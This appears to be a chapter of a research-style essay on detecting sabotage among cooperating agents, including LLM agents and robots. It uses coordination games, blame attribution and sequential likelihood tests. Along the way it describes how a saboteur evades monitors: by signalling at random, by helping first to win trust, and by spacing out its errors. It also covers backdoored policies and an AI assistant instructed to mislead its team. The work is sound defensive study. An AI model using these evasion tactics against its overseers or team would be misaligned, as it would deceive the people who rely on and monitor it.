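In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a small cooperative game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, chosen at random. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is.

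| Move | Effect on the joint score |
| --- | --- |
| Alice turns on a light on Bob's side, or leaves it off | 0 |
| Alice removes the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice ends the game | +1 |
| Bob guesses right | +10 |
| Bob guesses wrong | −10 |
| Bob declines to guess | +0.5 |

Alice can signal the animal by turning the light on for cat and off for dog, or the reverse. Both codes are equally good. If Alice and Bob use the same one, they earn 10 every round, and if they use opposite ones, they lose 10 every round. If Alice ignores the animal and tosses a coin for the light, Bob guesses right half the time and they average 0. A competent partner who uses the opposite code therefore does more harm than one who signals at random, because Bob reads accurate signals backwards. Removing the wall loses 5 but guarantees the 10 for a correct guess, for a net gain of 5.

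Suppose Alice is a saboteur who knows that Bob reads "on" as cat. She turns the light on for dogs and leaves it off for cats, so Bob is always wrong and the team loses 10 a round. No other move would do as much damage. An honest Alice who means "dog" by "on" would send exactly the same signals, so the likelihood ratio between the two stays at 1 however many rounds they play, as it did for the saboteur and the friend who plans backwards.

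Suppose that one partner in 100 is such a saboteur, and that the others are honest and picked a code by tossing a coin. If a partner's signals mislead Bob every time, the probability that the partner is a saboteur is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%

A guesser would lose ten rounds in a row only once in 1,024 tries, so ten straight losses rule out guessing. But if we applied the below-chance test that psychologists use to detect malingering, we would accuse half of the honest partners in this game of sabotage.

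A saboteur who has never met Bob does not know his code either, so her first signal misleads him only half the time. If it helps him, she will switch codes, and Bob will see one success followed by only failures. This can expose her, because a partner with a fixed code cannot produce that record.

If Bob is the suspect, Alice can check him by removing the wall. He then sees the animal, so their codes no longer matter, and an honest Bob will guess right. A saboteur can also guess right to protect his cover, or guess wrong, which loses the team 15 points in all but is hard to explain innocently.

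### Reading the signal the other way

Bob can learn more by changing how he responds. After a run of failures, he reverses his reading, so that "on" now means dog. If Alice has honestly been using that code, the team goes from losing 10 every round to earning 10. The same happens if Alice is a saboteur who does not notice the change, because her lies now lead Bob to the right answer. A saboteur who does notice will switch too, and the losses will resume.

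The test can go wrong if Alice is also trying to fix the problem. If she and Bob both switch after every failure, their codes will never match, and each will seem to be avoiding a match. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two driverless Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other through. Bob should therefore reverse his reading once and keep the reversed reading for several rounds to see how Alice reacts to each result.

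| Alice | After a success | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a fixed code | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Is trying to agree on a code | Keeps it | Switches |
| Is a saboteur who tracks Bob's reading | Switches | Keeps it |
| Signals at random | No pattern | No pattern |

Switching codes after a success suggests sabotage, because an honest partner who understands the game has no reason to give up a code that has just earned 10 points.

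A saboteur can avoid this pattern by signalling at random. If Bob keeps guessing, the team averages 0 points a round, 10 fewer than it would with a shared code. If she misled him every time, the team would score 20 fewer than with the code. Random signalling does half as much damage, but it makes her signals look like those of a partner who does not understand the game.

Hayler and colleagues found such partners when they put language models in Alice's position 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. The models had been told to score well with an unfamiliar partner. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, and a saboteur could copy this behaviour exactly.

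The warehouse case is harder because D's code need not be the reverse of B's. If D uses "blocked" to mean "reserved", some of the aisles it calls blocked will be clear and others will not. Reading "blocked" as "clear" would then send B into some blocked aisles, so D would fail the reversal test despite being honest. To discover this, B would have to think of comparing D's reports with the list of reservations.

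A larger vocabulary also allows more codes. Five signals can be matched to five meanings in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. B can still find the right code by checking what four of the signals refer to and getting the fifth by elimination, if D's code stays fixed and B knows what the five possible meanings are.

Even two honest attempts to establish a code can clash. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for a ten-round game in which a hidden rule scrambles Alice's signals to Bob, who learns the right answer after each round. In Gemini 3 Pro's program, Alice reports the right answer from the start. Bob declines to guess in round one and treats her first signal as an example of the code. In Grok 4.1 Fast's program, Alice spends the first two rounds sending both signals in a fixed order, whatever the right answers are. If Gemini's Bob were paired with Grok's Alice, he could mistake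 her first signal for a report and learn the code backwards.

### How badly honest strangers play together

Researchers measure the effect of unshared conventions by comparing self-play, in which an agent plays with its training partner or a copy of itself, with cross-play, in which separately built agents play together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* using Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Players must lay out each colour in ascending order, and they can use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. The maximum score is 25.

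Twelve agents trained by the same method averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. None of them had any incentive to sabotage a partner, yet the mixed pairs scored so low that a saboteur could have lowered their average by at most another 2.5 points. In one case, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

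Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels a game's interchangeable features, such as the colours in Hanabi, so that the two players in a training game see different labels. Each agent then looks for the policy with the best average score over all relabellings. In Cat and Dog, half of the relabellings would reverse the partner's code, so signalling would average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Removing the wall earns 5 under any labels, so an agent trained with other-play would remove it.

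In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict whether each card was playable, and self-play scores stayed at about 24. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an agent trained this way and 9.15 with a self-play agent. These results are six years old, and Hayler and colleagues report that the best current methods for playing with strangers score above 24.

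Language models that have had no such training still have the problem. Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write programs that play both roles in Cat and Dog:

| Who played Alice and Bob | Average score | Games that scored 0 or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same program | 9.75 | 0% |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 37% |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 51% |

The last row is close to what we would expect if each program had picked its code by tossing a coin. Pairs of programs both written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5, which is not far from perfect sabotage, but there were only three such pairs.

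The programs' codes followed rules, but such rules can produce opposite codes. Many programs matched the animals to the light settings in order, with cat before dog. Some then put "on" first, while others put "off" first, treating it as 0 and "on" as 1. Even partners who both used alphabetical order could disagree about which animal comes first if one worked in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

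Models that chose their moves during the game instead of writing a program first made the same mistake. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither code was better, then used "on" for cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code natural. More capable models are not reliably better at this. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 11%.

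A failure in a smaller version of Hanabi shows how suspicious an honest mistake can look. The maximum score was nine, and the team had only one life. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second, useless yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and had just drawn the red 1, which it could safely play. Gemini 3 Pro told GPT which of its cards were 1s. Gemini reasoned that GPT already knew about the older card, so the hint would identify the new one. But GPT assumed that Gemini was following a convention, used by many human players, of hinting only at cards that will be useful. It therefore thought both cards were playable and played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored 0.

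A saboteur who knew GPT's convention might well have chosen the same hint. Gemini could also have given a safer one. The right card was GPT's only red card, so a hint about red would have pointed to it alone. Anyone who saw only the moves could reasonably have suspected Gemini, but its written reasoning suggests that it was wrong about what GPT would infer.

A good move can look harmful at first too. Hayler and colleagues describe a game in which Bob's lever releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice can see which it is and must decide whether to jump. Jumping looks reckless, but Bob can work out that a sensible Alice would jump only if there were a trampoline, so he can pull the lever. An anomaly detector trained on more cautious players would probably flag the jump.

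Partners can avoid many of these failures by agreeing on a general rule in advance. Hayler and colleagues told the models in a short text to avoid any signalling code they could swap for an equivalent one. In a test with four models, every pair then removed the wall in Cat and Dog and scored 5. If a team has adopted such a rule, fewer honest members will mislead their partners by accident, so a misleading signal becomes stronger evidence of sabotage.

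The rule can also stop partners from developing a useful code. In a ten-round game without scrambled signals, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the rule, both models kept choosing the safe option and scored 50.

### Agents that learned to sabotage strangers

Agents can also learn to harm unfamiliar partners without anyone setting out to build a saboteur. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, wanted a varied set of agents, so that they could train another agent to work with all of their conventions. If a new agent already plays well with an existing one, their conventions are presumably compatible and the new one adds little variety. One way to encourage variety is therefore to reward each new agent for

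score with its own training partner − *α* × score with the most compatible earlier agent

where *α* sets how much variety matters.

The second term rewards an agent for doing badly with strangers, which the agent can do without adopting a new convention. It can instead learn what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake, an action that reveals whether the partner comes from the same training. In their example from Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together, the agent puts a plate in a strange place. Its training partner would pick the plate up, so if the plate stays there, the agent sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing from then on. It may otherwise cook the same way as the earlier agents.

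Sarkar and colleagues measured the effect in a simpler game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move at every step, and they score well if they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. When the researchers trained a second agent to score badly with the first, a player stepped off the line in 16% of the games between the two. The second agent also averaged only 1.62 out of 2 with its own partner, which the researchers attribute to the moves it wasted on handshakes.

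By the behavioural standard, this agent is a saboteur when it plays with strangers. Training favoured stepping off the line because doing so lowered the joint score with strangers, and would not have favoured it if that score had been fixed in advance. Sarkar and colleagues sought low scores with strangers only as a way to get variety, but the agent they produced shared the team objective with only some partners.

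This makes it harder to clear an unconventional teammate by checking how well it works with its old partners. An honest D with old habits would work well with robots from its old warehouse, but so would an agent that uses a handshake. The kind of harm is a better clue, because an action that follows an unfamiliar convention would have been good with a partner who shared it. Stepping off the line is bad with any partner, so no convention explains it, although a clumsy player might also do it.

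Other forms of sabotage are easier to confuse with honest play. Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play Overcooked with several agents. The players complained that two of the agents blocked their way and "just stood around the onions and did nothing", though training had not rewarded either one for doing badly with strangers.

Sarkar and colleagues prevent handshakes with a method they call mixed-play. In the first part of a practice game, the agent plays some moves with its own partner and some with a stranger. At a random moment, it returns to playing only with its own partner and earns the normal reward for the rest of the game. The agent can therefore no longer treat a plate that nobody has picked up as a sign that it will be rewarded for a low score.

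With a moderate amount of mixed-play in Balance Beam, no player stepped off the line, and the second agent got a perfect score of 2 with its own partner. With twice as much mixed-play, the second agent made the same moves as the first in 24% of their games, so the method had removed some of the variety it was meant to protect. In Overcooked, people averaged 3.68 with an agent that had learned from a set trained with mixed-play and 2.48 with an agent that had learned from a set trained without it.

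### When partners may not mean well

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces research on ad hoc teamwork back to 2005 and extends that approach to language models that meet without an agreed way of communicating. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) finds that the vast majority of existing work gives the agent and all its teammates a single common reward, so most of this research still assumes that teammates mean well.

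An observer's assumptions about its teammates can determine what it concludes about them. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes warehouse robots whose teammates may be cautious or reckless. The method starts with a list of possible types and assigns each teammate the type that makes its recorded actions most probable. If the list contains only cooperative types, the method will still assign one of them to a saboteur.

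Suppose Bob uses this method on ten signals from Alice. He reads "on" as cat for the first five rounds, losing each time, then reverses his reading for the last five. Alice is a saboteur who knew his code at the start and always sends the signal that would have misled him in the previous round. She therefore helps him by accident in round six, then switches her signals and misleads him again. Suppose also that each type with a rule follows it 95% of the time.

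| Type of partner | Signals that fit | Probability of all ten signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means dog by "on" | 6 | 0.000005 |
| Means cat by "on" | 4 | 0.00000001 |
| Signals at random | – | 0.001 |
| Saboteur who tracks Bob's reading | 10 | 0.6 |

If Bob leaves the last type off his list, he will conclude that Alice signals at random and does not understand the game. If he includes it, he will find her signals about 600 times as probable under sabotage as under random signalling. Almost all the evidence against the honest code comes from the rounds after she switches. Before Bob reverses his reading, the saboteur and the partner who means dog by "on" fit the record equally well.

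A longer list of types doesn't help Bob if the saboteur signals at random from the start. He could add a type for this saboteur, but it would fit the signals exactly as well as the type for an honest partner who doesn't understand the game.

Bob also needs to know how common each type is. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that when adversaries may join a team, researchers must specify how often they arrive, how varied they are, and how the reward depends on their number and type. They also ask researchers to define success for a team in which some members are probably working against it. A score of 5 in Cat and Dog is poor for two partners who share a code but very good if one of them may be a saboteur.

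*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models on two survival exercises, giving one member the worst possible ranking and an instruction to sabotage the result. The teams' performance fell only slightly. The paper's tentative explanation is that group discussion dilutes any contribution far from what the others think, and that this is also why these teams make poor use of their experts. Dilution limits the damage without anyone having to identify the saboteur, but an honest member whose unfamiliar answer is right would probably lose influence in the same way.

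## What the pattern of harm to the team's objective shows

A false report about an unused aisle adds as much to D's error rate as one that delays an urgent delivery, but the second is far more useful to a saboteur. B may therefore learn more about D by working out how much each error harmed the team and when the most harmful ones occurred.

### The harm of one action

We can define the harm of an action as

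harm = expected team return if D had taken a reference action − expected team return given the action D took

The return is the total reward from that point on, and everything else about the situation stays the same. Suppose the team can expect to deliver 12 parcels on time if D reports aisle 7 as clear, and 9 if D reports it as blocked. With "clear" as the reference action, the false report has a harm of 3. If C happens to make up the lost time, the harm is still 3, because the definition uses expected returns. A negative harm means D's action helped.

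This measure comes from research on training teams. If all members learn from one joint reward, each member's effect is hard to detect among everyone else's. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, reduced this problem by rewarding each agent with the team's result minus a baseline that does not depend on that agent's move. They tested the idea on 100 agents, each deciding whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents that learned from a difference of this kind did best, while those that learned from the joint result struggled.

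Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write the difference reward as

difference reward = *r*(*s*, *u*) − *r*(*s*, *u* with the agent's action replaced by *c*)

where *r* is the joint reward, *s* is the state of the world, *u* is the list of everyone's actions and *c* is a default action. The harm defined above is this quantity with its sign reversed, extended from one step's reward to the whole expected return.

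B needs a way to predict what would have happened under the reference action, such as a simulator. Foerster and colleagues instead train a "critic", a network that predicts the return from the full state and all the members' actions. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that such estimates rely on the agents having tried each action often enough in each state. Honest teams rarely try a saboteur's actions, so B's estimates may be least accurate for the actions it most needs to judge.

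### Choosing the reference action

Harm can be measured by comparing D's action with doing nothing. Tumer and Wolpert's "Wonderful Life Utility" replaces the agent's move with a fixed one. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains the name by saying that setting the move to zero is loosely like asking how the team would have done if the agent had never existed. Suppose the team can expect 11 parcels on time if D stays silent. The false report then has a harm of only 2, and silence has a harm of 0, so a free rider that never reports anything looks harmless.

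Foerster and colleagues use a different baseline, the average return over all the actions D might have taken, weighted by how likely D was to take each one. This avoids picking a default action and works well for training, but it is a poor way to judge a saboteur. If D always calls clear aisles blocked, the average equals the return from that false report, so the report has a harm of 0. If D lies half the time, the average is 10.5 parcels, so its lies have a harm of 1.5 and its true reports seem to help by 1.5. Every policy has an expected harm of exactly 0 when measured against its own average. *COSAC* (2026) extends this kind of baseline to teams whose members act in turn.

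Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, suggest choosing the default to suit the question. They would measure the harm done by a medicine against a placebo, and the harm done by a negligent doctor against standard clinical practice. B's question is closer to the doctor's case, so my default is the action that a competent member following the team's conventions would have taken.

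The harm also depends on what we assume this competent member knows. If it had only D's dusty readings, it would report the aisle as blocked too, and D's report would have a harm of 0. If it knows the aisle is clear, the harm is 3. The second assumption suits B better because it measures the damage without prejudging the cause.

Subtracting one expected return from another can hide harm that comes with an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again, but half of those it kills, 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues therefore count harm and benefit separately, and prove that the benefit minus the harm equals the difference in expected returns. A saboteur could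 speed up some parcels to offset the ones it delays, so B should keep separate records of D's harmful and helpful actions.

### Dividing the blame among several members

Suppose C and D both drive past aisle 7, which is clear, and both report it as blocked. The team delivers 10 fewer parcels because of the detours. Each robot's share of this loss depends on how the team uses their reports and on the method for dividing the blame.

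Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare several such methods. They start from the team's shortfall, the gap between the return of the best possible joint policy and the return the team gets. Three of their methods work as follows:

- *Marginal contribution* is how much the return would rise if one agent switched to its best policy and the others did not change.
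- *Shapley value* corrects the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the improvement that each agent brings.
- *Average participation* takes every possible group of agents and works out how much the group could gain by changing together. It splits that gain equally among the members who can make a difference and averages over all the groups.

In the warehouse, with A and B blameless, the methods give C and D these amounts of blame:

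| Method | Team closes the aisle only if both call it blocked | Team closes the aisle if either calls it blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal contribution | 10 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 5 each | 5 each |
| Average participation | 4 each | 1.3 each |

Marginal contribution assigns each robot blame for the whole loss if one true report would have kept the aisle open, but assigns neither any blame if both reports had to be true. Two saboteurs could therefore escape blame by supporting each other's false reports. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same in an experiment with four agents, all of which chose the wrong one of two levels. Marginal contribution assigned more blame in total than the team had lost when one agent could have fixed the problem alone, and none when two agents had to change together.

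The Shapley value always distributes exactly the shortfall, but it can give an agent more blame for playing better. In another experiment, one agent could override a second agent's moves and used a model of the second agent to plan when to do so. The team did best when this model was correct, but the first agent's Shapley value was lower with at least one incorrect model. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can distribute the whole shortfall, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents who contribute nothing to the loss, and never penalise better play. Average participation does not always distribute the whole shortfall, and it meets only a weaker version of the requirement never to penalise better play.

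Observers usually have to estimate the members' policies from limited data. In the experiments, treating the best estimate as the truth typically led to over-blaming an agent, and more so as uncertainty grew. The alternative is to give each agent the lowest blame consistent with the data. Triantafyllou and colleagues name this after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. This approach never over-blames anyone, but it assigns less total blame as the data gets worse.

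These methods concern average performance, while *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses responsibility for specific events. In either case, knowing that D lost the team 5 parcels does not explain why D acted as it did.

### Size, frequency, direction and stakes

Four properties of the harm may help B identify its cause. Size is how much D's harmful actions hurt the team on average, and frequency is how often D takes them. Direction is how often D's deviations hurt the team when they could have helped. Dependence on stakes is whether D errs more often when an error would hurt the team more.

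The direction of a deviation is useful evidence only if some deviations could help the team. If B compared C's actions with the best possible ones, no deviation could be an improvement, and every error by an honest robot would count as harmful. When B compares them with ordinary competent actions, a mistake can turn out to help, such as a needless detour that takes C past a spill nobody had reported.

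| Cause | Size | Frequency | Direction | Dependence on stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | Whatever the errors happen to cost | Set by the broken part | Mixed if the errors are random, but one-sided if the part is stuck or reversed | None |
| Unskilled | Whatever the errors happen to cost | Higher for hard decisions | Mostly harmful, with some lucky successes | None, apart from any effect of difficulty |
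| Unconventional | Large if partners rely on the signal | Every time partners misread the signal | Almost always harmful if the codes are opposite | None |
| Malicious | Large, unless the saboteur is hiding | Low, if the saboteur is hiding | Harmful, except when it helps in order to gain trust | More errors when they cost more |

The size and frequency of the harm are poor guides to its cause, because a badly placed honest robot can do enormous damage and a saboteur can keep its error rate as low as it likes. How the errors vary with the stakes is more revealing. A saboteur that can risk only a few errors has good reason to make them on important decisions, while an honest robot that takes extra care over important decisions would err more often on unimportant ones.

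### Ten errors in a hundred decisions

Suppose each robot makes 100 decisions, 10 of them high-stakes, and errs 10 times. An error on a high-stakes decision loses the team 20 parcels, and any other error loses 1. If a robot's errors are unrelated to the stakes, on average one of them falls on a high-stakes decision, and the team loses 20 + 9 = 29 parcels. Robot D makes 8 of its 10 errors on high-stakes decisions, which loses 160 + 2 = 162 parcels. D's error rate is 10%, the same as every other robot's, but its errors lose more than five times as many parcels.

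To find out how easily chance could produce this record, we count the ways to choose which 10 of the 100 decisions are errors. The probability that exactly *k* of the errors fall on high-stakes decisions is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(90, 10 − *k*) / C(100, 10)

Of the roughly 17.3 trillion ways to choose the 10 errors, 180,225 place 8 errors on high-stakes decisions, 900 place 9 there, and one places all 10 there. The probability of 8 or more is therefore 181,126 divided by 17.3 trillion, or about one in a hundred million.

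| Errors on high-stakes decisions | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- |
| 3 or more | 6% |
| 4 or more | 0.8% |
| 5 or more | 1 in 1,500 |
| 6 or more | 1 in 31,000 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 96 million |

A more cautious saboteur would be much harder to catch. If it made only 3 of its 10 errors on high-stakes decisions, the team would lose 67 parcels, more than twice the average loss from an honest robot, but 6% of honest robots would have a record at least as suspicious.

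The calculation rules out chance, but something other than sabotage could still link D's errors to the stakes. If D had no way of knowing which parcels were urgent, the pattern doesn't count against D, and B should look for another explanation.

### When important decisions are also hard

The most likely innocent explanation is that high-stakes decisions are also harder. Urgent parcels may arrive during the evening rush, when the aisles are cluttered and D's crude mapping software is less accurate. D would then make most of its errors on important decisions even if it didn't take their importance into account.

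Suppose D errs only on hard decisions, and all 10 high-stakes decisions are hard. The chance that 8 or more of its 10 errors fall on high-stakes decisions then depends on how many ordinary decisions are hard too:

| Hard decisions in total | Hard decisions with ordinary stakes | Probability that 8 or more errors are high-stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 1 in 96 million |
| 50 | 40 | 1 in 289,000 |
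| 30 | 20 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 in 87 |
| 12 | 2 | Certain |

In the last row, only two of D's ten errors can fall on ordinary decisions, so the other eight must fall on high-stakes ones. We should therefore expect an honest robot with poor software to produce the record that seemed almost impossible.

B can deal with this by comparing decisions of equal difficulty. In the row with 20 hard decisions, D got 8 of the 10 important ones wrong but only 2 of the 10 ordinary ones. Difficulty cannot explain this difference, and chance would produce one at least as large only once in 87 tries. In the fleet with ten unskilled robots for every saboteur, that would raise the odds of sabotage to at most about 9 to 1, and only if every saboteur would leave such a record. This is still strong evidence, but much weaker than a probability of one in a hundred million would be.

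To measure difficulty, B can check how often other robots of D's model get the same decisions wrong. B should also match the decisions on anything else that might cause errors, such as radio traffic during the rush. If there are too few hard decisions with ordinary stakes, no calculation can separate the effect of stakes from that of difficulty.

### A saboteur as a negative weight

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, describe both helpful and hostile agents with a single number. Applied to our team, their formula is

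D's reward = *ρ* × team reward − cost of D's action

D wants the team to do well if *ρ* is positive and is a saboteur if *ρ* is negative. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which uses the same weight, describes an agent as neutral when *ρ* is zero. A free rider that cares only about its own effort would fit that description.

Ullman and colleagues assume noisy rationality, with *β* again standing for skill. Suppose a false report costs the team *s* parcels and all reports take D the same effort. The probability of a false report is then

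- 1 / (1 + e^(*βs*)) for a loyal robot with *ρ* = 1
- 1 / (1 + e^(−*βs*)) for a saboteur with *ρ* = −1

Dividing the saboteur's probability by the loyal robot's gives a likelihood ratio of e^(*βs*). With *β* = 1, a false report that loses the team 0.1 parcels is 1.1 times as probable from the saboteur as from the loyal robot. The ratio rises to 7.4 for a loss of 2 parcels and 55 for a loss of 4. A true report reduces the odds of sabotage by the same factor. In this model, the harm an error does therefore directly measures how suspicious it is.

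The cost term can also represent the risk of exposure. Suppose each false report adds 1 unit of risk for the saboteur, and *β* = 3. The saboteur then lies about 6% of the time when the stakes are 0.1 and 95% of the time when they are 2. It concentrates its false reports on high-stakes decisions because the others are not worth the risk.

Ullman and colleagues tested their model against the judgements of 20 adults, who watched animations of a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. Participants judged whether the large agent was heading for one of the objects, helping the small agent or hindering it. Each of the 24 scenes was stopped at four points to see how judgements changed as evidence accumulated. For telling helping from hindering, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.73, compared with 0.44 for a rival model based on visual cues such as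 distance and movement. In one scene, the large agent stepped off the small agent's goal and blocked its path, and this single step counted as strong evidence of hindering for both the people and the model.

In another scene, the large agent pushed the small one a step closer to the flower and then went to the tree. People saw this as helping, but the model did not classify it that way because the small agent was already so close to the flower that a helper would not have needed to push it.

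The experiment shows that the model's reasoning is much like people's, but it did not test whether malice can be told from incompetence. The large agent's moves never failed, participants were told that both agents knew the layout of the maze, and "trying to help but making mistakes" was not an answer they could choose. A loyal robot with a dusty scanner or an opposite code could still seem to have a negative *ρ*.

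### Adding up evidence over time

B can update the likelihood ratio after each decision and stop when the evidence is strong enough, instead of waiting for all 100. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. As *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) describes it, the test accepts one hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, accepts the other if it falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise takes another observation. For two fully specified hypotheses, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

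Suppose B is willing to accuse 1% of innocent robots and miss 5% of saboteurs. Wald's approximate thresholds are then

- upper threshold = (1 − 0.05) / 0.01 = 95
- lower threshold = 0.05 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.05

*Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks* (2015) recommends adding logarithms, which is easier than multiplying ratios. In the negative-weight model with *β* = 1, each false report adds its stakes to the total and each true report subtracts them. The upper threshold is log 95, or about 4.6, so three false reports with stakes of 2 are enough to reach it, but it takes 46 with stakes of 0.1.

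The same method shows how much consistent harm should count against D. Suppose B looks only at D's deviations and records whether each one hurt or helped the team. A saboteur's deviations are harmful 95% of the time. The other rates below are also invented:

| Innocent cause | Chance that a deviation is harmful | Effect of a harmful deviation on the ratio | Effect of a helpful one | Harmful deviations in a row needed to reach 95 |
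| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random fault | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 | 8 |
| Weak skill | 80% | × 1.19 | × 0.25 | 27 |
| Opposite convention | 95% | × 1 | × 1 | Never reached |

Eight harmful deviations in a row are strong evidence against a random fault but only modest evidence against weak skill, because an unskilled robot's mistakes usually hurt the team. They are no evidence against an opposite convention, as with the partners in Cat and Dog whose codes were reversed. A fault that isn't random can also cause consistent harm. For example, a scanner stuck on "blocked" is wrong about every clear aisle. Those errors all have one cause, so B should not multiply the ratios as if each report were independent evidence.

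The error rates B chose apply only to the two hypotheses it tested. If B tests sabotage against a random fault, it will accuse about 1% of robots with random faults. But it will also accuse about 95% of robots with an opposite convention, because they produce the same record as saboteurs. B should therefore compare sabotage with each innocent cause, and suspect D only if sabotage explains D's record better than all of them do.

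B also has to specify how a saboteur would behave, but it rarely knows this. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests averaging the likelihood ratio over a range of plausible strategies, weighted by how probable each one seems beforehand. This makes the test less sensitive to a wrong guess, although it can still miss a saboteur whose strategy is outside the range.

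If B ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every report, chance alone would eventually produce a significant result, as *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) warns. The paper's remedy is Ville's inequality, which here guarantees that if the innocent hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often B checks.

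### A saboteur that helps first

A patient saboteur can defeat this test by helping the team until its teammates trust it. If D's first two deviations are helpful, the ratio of sabotage to a random fault falls to 0.01. That is below the lower threshold, so B stops the test and concludes that D is merely faulty. Even if B kept counting, after ten helpful deviations it would take 43 harmful ones in a row to bring the ratio to 95. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) gives this "sleeper agent" as a reason not to use the classical test, and instead repeats a test on a moving window of recent observations.

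Another option is CUSUM, a method for detecting when behaviour changes. It adds up log likelihood ratios in the same way but resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so D cannot build up credit by helping. With the same upper threshold, eight harmful deviations in a row trigger an alarm whatever D did before. However, B never finally clears anyone, and a robot with a random fault will set off a false alarm if B watches it for long enough.

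A change in behaviour does not prove malice. A scanner can get dusty overnight, and a robot with unusual signals may start to mislead people only when it gets new partners. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a change in one agent's policy can alter what the other agents observe and the rewards they receive, so if C's deliveries suddenly get worse, the cause may be a change in D.

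In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) studied 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant. The assistant helped with a trivia game for 10 rounds, then tried to mislead the team for 15. A language model trained to judge single rounds caught every adversarial round, but also flagged 17.8% of the helpful ones. At that rate, if errors in different rounds were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the 10 helpful rounds would be 86%. They therefore required several flagged rounds before classifying the assistant as malicious. A threshold of three worked best, with an accuracy of about 78%. The model only had to distinguish sabotage from help, so the result does not show how it would have classified an assistant that was trying to help but getting things wrong.

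The harm may not show up in the team's reward. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a policy and later activates with a trigger. It warns that rewards can look normal even while a backdoor is active. Its detector compares the probabilities that a policy gives to its actions with those from clean runs, and intervenes only when the difference persists for several steps. This could flag a saboteur before it does measurable harm, but it requires access to D's action probabilities.

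## Changing the situation and looking beyond actions

Robot B can test D instead of waiting for it to make a revealing error. B can have D fitted with a new scanner or send it down easier aisles, and see whether the false reports continue.

### Why an intervention can separate causes

A dusty scanner and an intent to deceive can produce the same record of false reports from D, however long B watches. Replacing the scanner makes the two explanations predict different records. If dust was causing the false reports, they stop, but a lying D has no reason to stop.

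Take the invented fleet of 1,000 robots again. The detector flagged 151 of them, including 9 saboteurs. The team gives every flagged robot a new scanner, then aisles so simple that any working robot gets them right, then an explicit statement of what "blocked" means. Suppose each step fixes 90% of the robots that have the matching problem and does nothing for the rest. Suppose also that an ordinary robot has a 2% chance of being flagged again, and that the saboteurs notice nothing and keep lying.

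| Cause | Flagged at first | Still misreporting after all three steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty | 36 | 3.6 |
| Unskilled | 50 | 5 |
| Unconventional | 40 | 4 |
| Ordinary | 16 | 0.3 |

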